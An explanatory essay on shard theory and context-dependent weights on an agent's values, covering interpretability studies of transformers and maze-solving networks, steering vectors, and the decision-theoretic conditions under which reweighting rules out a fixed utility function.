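# Context-dependent weights on an agent's internal values, and when they rule out a fixed utility function

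## What does it mean for an agent's values to have weights that depend on the situation?

Decision theory studies how agents choose. An agent is anything that selects among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the standard picture, an agent ranks its options on a single scale from worse to better and takes the highest. In another picture, the agent scores each option on several considerations, such as honesty and kindness, multiplies each score by that consideration's weight, and adds the results. These weights are context-dependent, which means that each consideration counts for more in some situations than in others. Most people will recognise themselves in this second picture. It is not obvious whether such an agent still has a single underlying scale, whether its choices are a compromise among its considerations, or whether neither description fits.

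### Utility functions, logits and softmax

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome on a stated list. It represents an agent's choices if the agent takes x over y exactly when x has the higher number (with a tie, it may take either). For choices without risk, only the order of the numbers matters, so if someone takes tea over coffee and coffee over water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent those choices as well as 300, 20, 1 do. The agent doesn't need to have these numbers in its head, because the function is only a summary of its choices. Some patterns of choice can't be represented by any utility function. If a person takes tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, the number for tea would have to be higher than itself.

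When outcomes are uncertain, the usual extension is expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Options are compared by these sums, so the distances between utilities matter as well as their order.

A fixed utility representation is a single function, on a stated set of outcomes, that accounts for an agent's choices in every context. We have to decide how finely to describe the outcomes before we can ask whether such a function exists.

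Neural networks that choose among options usually do so by chance, with the odds tilted. The network's computation ends in a raw score for each option, which engineers call a logit, and the softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(logit of a) / sum over all options b of exp(logit of b)

Only the gaps between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the choice probabilities. With two options, a gap of 0 gives each a 50% chance. A gap of 0.4 gives the option with the higher logit about a 60% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. For such an agent, "prefers A to B" means that A has the higher logit, so the agent picks A more often than B, but not every time.

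A language model assigns a logit to each possible next word fragment and builds its reply one fragment at a time. Treating a whole reply as one option with one logit is a convenient simplification.

### Shard theory

The question in its present form comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a September 2022 essay on the AI Alignment Forum. In one of their examples, a person sees a friend smile, and the reward centre in the person's brain activates. Credit assignment, the process by which a learning system traces a reward back to whatever led to it, then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that came before, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates an influence on later decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and they propose that human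 values consist of shards.

In the Alignment Forum's reference entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as computations that activate in particular contexts and steer behaviour, in both biological and artificial networks. Reinforcing a shard's circuits makes them more likely to fire again on similar inputs, which is why the shard's influence depends on context. How strongly the shard acts in other situations depends on how its training generalises.

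Shard theory does not assume that training by reward produces an agent with a single goal, whether that goal is the reward itself or what the reward was meant to measure. A shard need not be a small rational agent, and some may be little more than reflexes that are inactive most of the time. Daniel Filan, introducing an interview with Pope on his podcast AXRP (2023), asked whether superhuman AI would look like coherent utility optimisation or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

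An agent may have both contextual influences and a fixed utility function. Influences that come and go can still add up to consistent choices, and training might well reinforce a habit of checking decisions for waste as one of those influences. If an agent's shards keep interfering with each other, it can do better by the standards of every shard by settling on a common policy. So showing that an agent has many contextual influences is not enough to show that it has no utility function.

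### The trouble with the definition

A more basic objection is that the theory may claim too little to be wrong. One can divide almost any policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) into parts that matter in some situations and not in others. For example, a chess program that only maximises its chance of winning might have one part that deals with king safety and mainly affects its moves in the middlegame, and another that deals with promoting pawns and mainly affects its moves in the endgame. Both parts are contextually activated computations that influence decisions, but the program has only one goal.

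Fabien Roger made a version of this point by comparing shard theory with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo has a value network that estimates how good a position is, and on Roger's reading, shard theory replaces that network with a bunch of shards. He doubted that this changes any predictions, because neural networks often learn context-dependent things anyway and AlphaGo's value network is probably full of them.

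The objection is right about the weak form of the theory. The stronger form holds that the pieces are *values*. One might score options by friendship and another by sweetness, and these are different things to care about, not different calculations serving one aim. The chess program does not fit that description. But the stronger form needs a way to tell a value from a calculation, and the early statements of the theory did not supply one. They describe shards as bidding for plans but don't specify how much weight each bid carries or how the bids combine. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* criticizes the theory for having no way to attach numbers to its concepts, which makes it hard to prove any particular shard explanation wrong.

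That proposal's remedy is game theory, the mathematics of interacting choosers. *Shard Theory*, by Udell and Noosphere89, similarly suggests that the more sophisticated shards in a large network play something like negotiation games with each other, which might explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement). Game theory would make the account quantitative, but it requires shards to be capable of strategy, which seems implausible for a shard as simple as a reflex.

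A researcher could also take the definition more literally and look for shards in the record of training. Reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters through many small updates. The researcher could group the updates that push the network in similar directions and call each direction a shard, so that a computer could find "the product of similar reinforcement events". This would be difficult in practice because each update contains as many numbers as the network has parameters. The method could also find directions that don't correspond to anything one would call a value, so someone would still have to check how each direction affects behaviour.

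The best-developed test examined a network's behaviour and then its internals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that earlier researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

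Mini and colleagues tried to predict which way the network would go in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They used the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time in mazes not used for fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using these distances improved the predictions but removed well under half of the errors.

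This does not show on its own that the weights shift. An agent with fixed tastes for cheese and corners and a fixed dislike of walking would also go to the cheese when it was near and to the corner when it was not. It is harder to explain this way why the straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after Mini and colleagues had controlled for the number of steps. Walls make the two distances differ, and only the number of steps affects how far the agent has to walk. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese close by activates the pursuit of it. One could still write down a utility function that includes straight-line distance, but few people would have thought of it before seeing the data.

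They found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that correspond to positions in the maze. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers across all 128 channels to a high value often drew the network towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so the search must have missed other cheese-related circuits.

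This answers part of the complaint, because the shard hypothesis led to a prediction that could have failed, and an influence concerned with one target had parts that one can locate and alter. But the network is small and takes pictures of mazes as input, and the experiment did not measure a weight in the sense of a number that multiplies a score.

### A model with numbers

A simple additive model does contain such a number. Let the agent have several internal values, where an internal value is a learned influence that scores options by one consideration. Write f_i(a) for the score that value i gives option a, and w_i(c) for the weight of value i in context c. Then

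logit of a in context c = sum over i of w_i(c) × f_i(a)

and the softmax rule turns the logits into choices. A dormant shard is a value whose weight is zero in the present context. How a network could produce such a sum, and change the weights within it, is a matter of its architecture.

The model makes one strong assumption, that context affects only the weights. A blunt remark gets the same honesty score in every context, and only the weight on honesty changes. Real networks may well violate this assumption. But if we have an independent way to determine the scores, the assumption makes the model refutable, which the description of an agent as "a bunch of shards" is not. Suppose an agent has two values and ten options. In any one context, two weights must account for nine gaps between logits, and for most sets of nine gaps, no pair of weights will fit.

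Suppose an AI system is helping to write a short note about a patient whose doctors diagnosed the illness late, and has two drafts to choose from. Draft A states plainly that earlier tests would probably have helped. Draft B mentions the tests only vaguely and dwells on how well the family looked after the patient. Draft A scores 3 for honesty and 1 for kindness, while draft B scores 1 for honesty and 3 for kindness.

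In a consultation note to a physician reviewing the case, the weights are 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness. Draft A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and draft B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The gap is 0.4, so the system picks A about 60% of the time. In a condolence message to the patient's widow, the weights are 0.4 for honesty and 0.6 for kindness. The two scores swap, and the system picks B about 60% of the time.

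| Context | Weights (honesty, kindness) | Logit of A | Logit of B | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | (0.6, 0.4) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Condolence message | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 40% |
| Consultation, both weights doubled | (1.2, 0.8) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 69% |

The first two rows show a preference reversal, since the preferred draft changes while the drafts and their scores stay the same. The gap between the logits is always twice the difference between the two weights, so the reversal happens when honesty and kindness have equal weight. In the third row, doubling both weights makes the system more decisive but doesn't change which draft it prefers. Only a change in the ratio of the weights counts as reweighting, and only reweighting can reverse a preference in this model.

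The reversal looks weak to an outside observer, because the system still sends the widow the blunt draft two times in five. The observer can therefore infer very little about the system's weights from a single choice.

### Four things that "context" can mean

Whether a reversal like this one rules out a fixed utility function depends on what changed between the two rows, and "context" can mean at least four different things.

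In the example, the situation is the state of the world. The reader is a widow in one case and a physician in the other, and the same words will affect them differently. Writing to them differently is no more inconsistent than carrying an umbrella only when it rains. If "blunt note to a physician" and "blunt note to a widow" count as two outcomes, a single utility function can rank both.

The weights could also depend on the wording of the request. Suppose the physician, the case and the purpose stay the same, but the instruction says "write a note to a colleague" instead of "write a case review". If the weights change, they do so even though no fact about the outcome has changed. A fixed utility function can describe this change only if the phrasing counts as part of the outcome, which is hard to defend unless the phrasing carried information about what the physician wanted.

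The weights can also depend on the menu, meaning the set of options on offer. If a third draft that lists every mistake the doctors made is added, draft A may look moderate beside it. With fixed weights, the softmax rule keeps the odds between A and B at about 3 to 2 whatever else is on the menu. So if adding the third draft changes those odds, that suggests the choice depends on something other than a fixed score for each draft.

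The weights can also depend on when the system chooses. It may plan in the morning to send draft A, then prefer the other draft in the evening because kindness now weighs more, even though the reader and the two drafts are the same. A function that ranks "A, chosen in the morning" and "A, chosen in the evening" separately would describe every choice correctly. But the system would still undo its own plans and waste any work it had put into draft A during the day.

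## How does a network add up influences and still change their weights?

The additive model requires a network that multiplies each contribution by a factor that depends on the context and adds the results. Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, do both, but it is harder to say whether these contributions are values.

### The last step of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or word fragments) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one, which researchers call the residual stream. The stream passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. Each of these components computes a new vector and adds it to the stream rather than overwriting what is already there.

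After the last layer, the network rescales the sum and uses it to compute the logits. It has a fixed "unembedding" vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the rescaled stream, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so, leaving out some fixed constants,

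logit of token t = (1/s) × sum over components k of (h_k · u_t)

Here h_k is the vector that component k added, u_t is the unembedding vector of token t, and s is the size of the whole sum. Splitting a logit into one contribution per component in this way is called direct logit attribution.

Suppose a doctor puts both drafts of the note into the prompt and asks the system to reply with one letter, A or B. The two options are now two tokens with one logit each. If one component carried honesty, another carried kindness, and s were 1, direct logit attribution would give these numbers:

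| Component | Adds to A, consultation | Adds to B, consultation | Adds to A, condolence | Adds to B, condolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Kindness | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Real networks sometimes keep competing contents apart in this way, though the evidence here is about facts rather than goals. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) applied direct logit attribution to three families of language models that had to track two competing facts, one about reality and one about an alternative such as an image. A few attention heads in the late layers wrote each fact into the output, and the two sets of heads did not overlap in any of the models.

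### Where the context comes in

An attention head multiplies each earlier token's vector by a fixed matrix, averages the results using attention weights, and adds that average to the stream. It computes the weights anew for each input by comparing the current token with each of the others. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so a head that attends more to one part of the prompt must attend less to the rest. If a head gave the candid sentences in the drafts a weight of 0.6 after the word "consultation" and 0.4 after "condolence", it would add a third less from those sentences after "condolence".

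Feed-forward blocks contain thousands of units, and each unit has a fixed vector that it can add to the stream. The unit's activation, a number computed from the stream, determines how much of the vector it adds. In many recent models, the activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is close to zero, the unit adds almost nothing, even if the other number is large. For example, one number could reflect how honest a draft is and the other who will read it.

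Some models also replace the feed-forward block with a set of smaller networks, called experts. A router computes a score for each expert, runs only the few with the highest scores, and multiplies their outputs by factors based on those scores before adding them. If a value depended entirely on one expert, its weight would be zero whenever the router left that expert out, like the weight of a dormant shard. But training doesn't require experts to correspond to values.

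Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, worked out the context-dependent factors in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a list of separate channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a fixed strength. A head's addition to the stream then becomes

sum over channels k of σ_k × (v · a_k) × b_k

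where v is the head's attention-weighted average, a_k and b_k are the channel's input and output directions, and σ_k is its strength. Training fixes everything except v. Each output direction therefore pushes the logits of the same tokens up or down every time, and the input only determines how hard and with which sign.

The clearest example is a task in which the model completes sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". One channel favours words like "her" and "she". Its coefficient averages +0.65 when the sentence is about a woman and −0.27 when it is about a man. Another channel also favours feminine words and has a much larger fixed strength, but its coefficient is about the same for men and women (0.76 and 0.77), so it doesn't help the model choose.

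Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the coefficients of all the gender-related channels with their averages for the opposite gender. In sentences about men, the average lead of "he" over "she" went from +2.5 to −1.1, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions became "she". In sentences about women, the lead of "she" fell only from +2.8 to +1.0, and fewer than 5% of the predictions flipped. They had to make the channels several times stronger than they are in the network to reverse nearly all the predictions in both directions. The channels affect the choice of pronoun, but in sentences about women, that choice must depend mostly on other parts of the network.

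### A shared divisor

The 1/s in the formula for the logits comes from a normalisation step, which divides the stream by its size, s. When one component adds a larger vector, s usually grows and the other components' contributions shrink. Some models of human choice contain a similar division.

At the last step, the same s divides every contribution, so it only changes the common scale of the weights and can't reverse a preference. If an influence unrelated to the drafts doubled s, A's lead in the consultation would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and its chance from 60% to 55%.

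Normalisation in earlier layers could let one influence change the ratio between two others. Each component usually takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as its input, so a strong influence in layer 5 shrinks the rest of what layer 6 receives. Components don't respond proportionally to their input, so this shrinking may, for example, close a gate that was open.

The shared divisor also complicates experiments that remove a component to see how much it mattered. In the consultation, honesty adds 1.2 to A's lead and kindness subtracts 0.8, leaving a lead of 0.4. Without honesty the lead would be −0.8, but if the divisor s also fell by a fifth, it would be −1.0. That is a drop of 1.4, which overstates honesty's contribution of 1.2. If kindness had also favoured A, the smaller divisor would have increased its effect and offset part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language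 Models* (2024) confirmed that changes in the divisor partly compensate for removed heads, though the size of the effect was noisy and hard to summarise.

Normalisation may not matter much to what a finished model can do. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from every size of GPT-2. In GPT-2 XL, the largest, prediction loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose by only 0.03. In these models, direct logit attribution gives each component's direct effect exactly. But the result covers only an old family of models predicting ordinary text, and a small average increase in loss could hide larger changes in the few cases where two values conflict.

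### Weight or content?

Direct logit attribution gives the product of a weight and a score, which can be split in more than one way. In the consultation, honesty adds 1.8 to A and 0.6 to B. That could be a weight of 0.6 on scores of 3 and 1, or a weight of 0.3 on scores of 6 and 2. This is harmless as long as we keep the same units in every context.

The ambiguity is worse between contexts. In the condolence message, honesty adds 1.2 to A and 0.4 to B. Its weight may have fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 while the scores stayed the same, or the weight may still be 0.6 and the scores may have fallen to 2 and 0.67, because the network gives both drafts lower honesty scores when the reader is a widow. Both explanations produce the same contributions, so measuring the contributions more precisely won't distinguish them. We need an independent measure of the scores, or an assumption that they stay the same.

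A factor that changes with the input is not by itself evidence of a changing weight. The pronoun channels' coefficients depend on the input, but they carry information about whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. That is information about the right answer, so it is closer to a score than to a weight. The scores of the two drafts would also have to come from the input, since the drafts are in the prompt.

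A change in honesty's weight would change its contribution to every draft by the same fraction, whether there were two drafts or ten. If its contribution to A fell by a third and its contribution to B stayed the same, no single change of weight could account for both.

The network might also not have separate components for honesty and kindness. The sums in the table could come from one component that adds 2 to both drafts in both contexts and another that adds 0.2 to A and subtracts 0.2 from B in the consultation, and does the reverse in the condolence message. The second component would represent bluntness, and context would determine whether bluntness raises or lowers a draft's score.

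Components of real networks often don't have a single function either. Ahmad and colleagues examined a head in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had described as copying names. One of its channels separates names from actions, another picks out names that matter in the sentence, and a third responds to the first token of any text. On the pronoun task, they could discard about 97% of the channels across the network and still get the same prediction in 86% of cases. On a task about choosing a later year, discarding about 95% preserved only a third of the predictions.

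### Pain against points

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (February 2026), Bianco and Shiller looked inside a language model as it made something like a trade-off between values. They told Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to choose 1, 2 or 3 and maximise its points, with each number earning that many points. In some prompts they added that choosing 3 would cause it pain, and in others that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. They described the intensity either as a rating from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "intense".

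| Prompt | Clear answers | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain for 3, rating | 498 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain for 3, words | 399 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure for 2, rating | 497 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure for 2, words | 400 | 1 | 397 |

The model gave up a point to avoid even the mildest pain, so we can't infer from these answers how much pain it would accept for a point. It nearly always gave up a point for pleasure when the pleasure was rated with a number, and almost never when it was described in words.

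Bianco and Shiller first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activations. The probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first two layers. But the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure", and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, so the results don't show that the probes would work on new ones. Probes also recovered the stated intensity fairly well, especially from the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks.

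A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. To test for use, Bianco and Shiller computed the average difference between activations on pleasure prompts and on pain prompts, and added multiples of this vector while the model ran. They measured the gap between the logits of "2" and "3" (the first minus the second), which was 1.25 without any change. Small additions had almost no effect. In the last layer they studied, the largest addition raised the gap by 0.94 and the largest subtraction lowered it by 1.56. When they instead used a vector that points from "3" to "2" in the unembedding, the same amounts moved the gap by about 50 and 59.

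Intervening on the attention output one layer earlier moved the gap the most, by about 2 in either direction. No single head there was responsible. Replacing all 16 heads' activations with their pleasure or pain averages produced a difference of 0.19 between the pleasure and pain versions, and replacing those of head 2 or head 3 alone produced a difference of 0.06. Removing the pleasure-minus-pain direction from the last layer studied lowered the gap by only 0.125. Some of these tests used few prompts and had no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

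Bianco and Shiller conclude that the mechanism is spread over many parts that can stand in for each other. That is plausible, but there are two other reasons to expect weak control. They studied only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, and much of the weighing may happen in later ones. Also, pain for choosing 3 and pleasure for choosing 2 are both reasons to choose 2, so it is unclear which way a shift from pain to pleasure should push the choice, even in a model that cares a great deal about both. The experiment shows that a description of pain or pleasure leaves traces that can affect a choice, but it did not isolate a weight on pain or show one changing.

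### What steering can show

Bianco and Shiller added a steering vector. Researchers make a steering vector by comparing a network's activations on two kinds of input, then add it to the activations on other inputs to change the network's behaviour.

The maze-solving network, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, provided an early example in 2023. It is a convolutional network, a type designed for images, not a transformer. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They also made a vector for the top-right corner. Adding that one made the network more likely to head there, but subtracting it had no effect.

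If the cheese vector controlled a weight on cheese, adding a second copy should have made the network pursue cheese more. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that subtraction removed the network's information about the cheese instead of reducing its weight on cheese. However, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects, as we would expect if the two influences are at least partly separate and add up.

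Even a steering vector that works in both directions may not change a weight. In the consultation, draft A leads by 0.4. Switching to the condolence message's weights changes the lead to −0.4, but so does a steering vector that always subtracts 0.8 from A's lead. Now suppose that in another pair, A scores 3 on both honesty and kindness and B scores 1 on both. A leads by 2 under either set of weights, but the steering vector cuts its lead to 1.2. An experimenter who tries only one pair of drafts can't tell reweighting from a constant push towards B.

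### Competing values inside one model

More recent work has looked directly for values such as honesty and helpfulness. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, studied six language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with good and bad answers and trained a probe on every attention head to distinguish the good answers from the bad. For each of honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and coherence, fewer than 3% of the heads in Qwen3-8B had a probe accuracy above 80%.

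They then suppressed the 15% of heads with the best probes for each value and had another language model grade the answers. In Llama3.1-8B, the share of honest answers fell from 61% to 14%, and that of helpful answers from 85% to 34%. Suppressing the same number of random heads lowered these shares to 41% and 77%. So the selected heads matter more than others, although suppressing random heads also made honest answers much less common.

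The heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped, and suppressing those for one value also weakened the others. Within the shared heads, honesty and harmlessness mostly used directions at right angles, so one head can carry both without mixing them up. But a head that distinguishes true answers from false ones might be part of the model's knowledge rather than its motivation, and suppressing it would make the answers less honest in either case.

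In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. For example, a request for a glowing review of a café the user hasn't visited sets honesty against helpfulness. They stated in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) which value should come first, then reversed that priority without changing the request. Another language model scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two scores showed which value the response favored.

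Che and Wu tried to predict the winner from the activations of five models. In the simplest version of their method, each value i has a fixed number λ_i, and the activations in context c supply one further number, z(c):

predicted lead of value i over value j = (λ_i − λ_j) × z(c)

They fitted the numbers on some pairs of values and tested them on a pair they had left out. Each model's average score was between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions were better for conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy than for conflicts between protective values such as privacy and fairness. With labels from the tested pair, they could predict the outcome before the model began its reply, with scores of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier given only the text.

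They also steered Qwen2.5-7B along directions fitted without data from the pair of values being tested. The difference between the two values' scores changed by an average of 43 points across eight pairs from one end of the tested range to the other. It changed by 3 points with random directions and by 59 with directions fitted to the pair itself.

Of this group of studies, this one comes closest to measuring a priority between values inside a language model, but its formula is not the additive model with a separate weight for each value. Context enters through a single number, z(c), which scales every difference at once and can only put the values in one order or its exact reverse. Che and Wu corrected for each pair's average separately, so their results don't imply that the models' values are ordered this rigidly. But allowing a second number improved the predictions very little, and steering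 with a direction from a different pair usually worked too. Much of what they found could be one general dial between doing what the user asks and being careful, like the bluntness dial above. They say they have not identified the mechanism the models use.

None of these experiments tested for weights directly, which would require varying the options as well as the context. An experimenter could write ten drafts, have people score them for honesty and kindness, and look for a part of the network whose contributions to all ten logits follow the honesty scores. In the condolence message, those contributions should all shrink by the same fraction. If the experimenter then restored them to their size in the consultation, honesty should affect the system's choice as much as it does there.

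## When is context-dependent weighting still one fixed utility function?

Even if an agent's measured weights differ between two contexts, it may still rank its options by one fixed utility function, because some changes in the weights don't change any ranking.

### Proportional weights

Two contexts give the same ranking exactly when the weights in one are a positive multiple of the weights in the other, provided the options are varied enough. They are varied enough if, for any mixture of gains and losses on the agent's values, some pair of options differs by that mixture or a scaled copy of it.

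One half of the proof is short. Write d_i for option a's lead over option b on value i. The agent ranks a above b in context c when

sum over i of w_i(c) × d_i > 0

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the whole sum by that number, so a positive sum stays positive and the ranking doesn't change.

Suppose an agent with positive weights on honesty and kindness is choosing between two drafts, one of which is 1 point more honest and t points less kind than the other. The agent prefers the more honest draft when t is less than honesty's weight divided by kindness's weight. This ratio is therefore the most kindness the agent will give up for a point of honesty. If the ratio differs between two contexts, then for any t between the two ratios, the agent will prefer the more honest draft in one context and the kinder draft in the other.

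In the running example, the exchange rate is 1.5 in the consultation and 0.67 in the condolence message. Draft A is 2 points more honest than draft B and 2 points less kind, so t is 1. The preference reverses because t lies between the two exchange rates.

A more general proof covers any number of values, and weights that are zero (a dormant shard) or negative. Let p and q be the weight vectors in two contexts, each rescaled to length 1, and let the first option's scores minus the second's equal p − q. The first option's lead is then a positive multiple of p · (p − q) = 1 − p · q in the first context and of q · (p − q) = p · q − 1 in the second. Two different vectors of length 1 have a dot product below 1, so the lead is positive in the first context and negative in the second. The proof leaves out only an agent whose weights are all zero, which has no preferences.

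If an agent ranks draft A above draft B in one context and below it in another, no utility function on the drafts alone can represent both rankings, because it would have to assign A both a higher and a lower number than B.

If a context multiplies all the weights by the same positive factor k, a softmax policy changes only in how sharply it chooses, with the odds between any two options raised to the power k. One utility function still fits, with one extra number per context for the sharpness. The factor also doesn't change how an agent ranks gambles by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Bangkok is exactly as good to you as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok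 and Cardiff represent these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5, which are the first three numbers multiplied by 4 with 1 added.

### How much the ratio can move when there are few options

The proof needs a rich set of options, but many real agents face only a few. If an agent only ever chooses between A and B, its choice depends only on which weight is larger. If the weights sum to 1, honesty's weight in the consultation can change from 0.6 to any other value above 0.5, up to 1, and the agent will still prefer A.

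An observer who sees only these two drafts can't use the odds to tell a change in the ratio of the weights from a change in their scale. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), A leads by 1.6 and the system picks it 83% of the time. Weights of (2.4, 1.6), which are the original weights of (0.6, 0.4) multiplied by four, give the same lead and therefore the same odds.

A third draft, C, narrows the range. It mentions the earlier tests in one gentle but clear sentence and scores 2.4 for honesty and 2 for kindness.

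| Honesty's weight divided by kindness's | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Above 1.67 | A, C, B |
| Between 1 and 1.67 | C, A, B |
| Between 0.71 and 1 | C, B, A |
| Below 0.71 | B, C, A |

The consultation, at 1.5, falls in the second row. Honesty's weight can now move only between 0.5 and 0.625 before the ranking changes. Each additional pair that trades honesty against kindness at a new rate adds another threshold, and when the options include every possible rate, any change in the weight changes some ranking. Pairs in which one draft is better on both values add no threshold, since any positive weights rank them the same way.

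### Values that interact

Up to now a point of honesty has been worth the same whatever a draft's kindness. Suppose instead that the agent's utility function is

u = f1 + f2 + f1 × f2 = (1 + f2) × f1 + f2

where f1 is honesty and f2 is kindness. An extra point of honesty is now worth 1 + f2. It adds 2 to the utility of draft A, which has a kindness of 1, and 4 to the utility of draft B, which has a kindness of 3. An observer who assumed a plain weighted sum might think that honesty's weight had doubled, although the function is the same throughout.

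The observer can catch this error by offering the same two drafts in both contexts. Interaction makes the effective weight depend on the drafts themselves, so it can't reverse the order of a given pair when only the context changes. (With this particular function, A and B tie at 7 everywhere.)

Philosophers call this the question of whether value is additive. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive when a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and lists familiar exceptions. A knife and fork are very useful together but not much use apart, and a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists. G. E. Moore called such wholes "organic unities" in 1903.

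Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to a common kind of moral argument that assumes the effects of different moral factors add together. The arguer compares two cases that differ in only one factor and, if they seem equally bad, concludes that the factor has no moral importance of its own. In a pair of cases from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, who came to do the same, watches his cousin drown by accident. Both seem equally wicked, so the arguer concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Kagan replies that this follows only if a factor that matters in any case must matter in every case. If factors multiply, one of them can matter a great deal in some cases and not at all in others.

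Studying an agent's values by varying one score at a time can lead to the same mistake. If u were f1 × f2, honesty would make no difference to the utility of a draft with a kindness of 0. An experimenter who varied honesty only in such drafts would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about it.

When an agent's values interact, its utility function can often be written as a sum in which each factor's weight depends on the others. For example, f1 + f2 + f1 × f2 is the same function as (1 + f2) × f1 + f2, where the weight on f1 depends on f2. "The weights vary" and "the values interact" can therefore describe the same agent. Varying weights can rule out a fixed utility function only when they depend on something outside the options.

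### When a sum would have done

Some interactions come from the choice of units. Adding 1 to the function above gives (1 + f1) × (1 + f2). The logarithm of that product is log(1 + f1) + log(1 + f2), a sum with no interaction term. It ranks all options with positive scores in the same order as the original function, so an observer who sees only rankings can't tell the two apart.

Other interactions can't be removed by any change of units. Let u = f1 + f2 + f1 × f2², and write each option as (honesty, kindness). Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie at 1, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) tie at 2. Suppose some function of honesty plus some function of kindness gave the same ranking. Adding the equations for the two ties and cancelling the terms for zero would show that (1, 2) and (2, 1) also tie. But their utilities are 7 and 5, so no such sum exists.

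The requirement that ties combine in this way is the Thomsen condition. It is part of the research, going back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, on when a ranking has an additive utility function. Another requirement is independence, which means that if two options have the same score on some value, changing that shared score must not change their order. With only honesty and kindness, independence requires little more than that the effect of extra honesty, whether good, bad or neutral, be the same at every level of kindness, and likewise for extra kindness at every level of honesty.

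The theorems also need the scores to be adjustable, so that a change on one value can offset a change on another. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that deriving an additive utility requires at least two adjustable values when independence and the Thomsen condition are both assumed, and at least three when only independence is assumed. Christophe Gonzales gives an example with only two adjustable values in which independence holds and the Thomsen condition fails. These requirements matter for agents with some all-or-nothing values, such as a rule that a draft either breaks or keeps.

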